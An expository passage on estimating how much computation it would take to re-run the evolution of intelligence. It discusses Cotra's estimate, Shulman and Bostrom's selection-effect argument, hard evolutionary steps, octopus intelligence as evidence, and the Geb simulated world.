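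Cotra's estimate could also be too low, because it counts the activity of nervous systems but leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies, food, predators and weather. A simpler environment would need less computation, but it might omit whatever made intelligence useful.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined another reason in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Intelligent observers can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rarely that happens, so we cannot tell from our own existence whether Earth was typical or extremely lucky. If intelligence evolves on one suitable planet in a million, repeating evolution would take about a million attempts on average, or 10⁴⁷ operations by Cotra's method.

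The dates of major steps in evolution don't settle how hard intelligence is to evolve either. Suppose intelligence requires several steps, each of which usually takes much longer than a planet remains habitable. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, they will tend to be spread fairly evenly over the habitable period, so a history like Earth's would look much the same whether the steps were very hard or almost impossible.

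Shulman and Bostrom found better evidence in abilities that evolved more than once. Octopuses and vertebrates both have good memories and can solve problems, but their last common ancestor had a much simpler nervous system. Human existence required these abilities to evolve only in the vertebrate lineage, so it does not explain why they also evolved in octopuses. This suggests that evolving an octopus's abilities from a simple nervous system was not extraordinarily unlikely. It is weaker evidence about the likelihood of earlier steps, such as the origin of complex cells, or of the later step to human intelligence, which happened only once.

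Compute is clearly the first limit for anyone who wants to repeat evolution. Even with enough compute, they might run into a limit that digital worlds have already met. One such world, Geb, became only slightly more complex with each tenfold increase in scale, and nobody knows what a simulated world would have to contain for intelligence to stay useful to its inhabitants.
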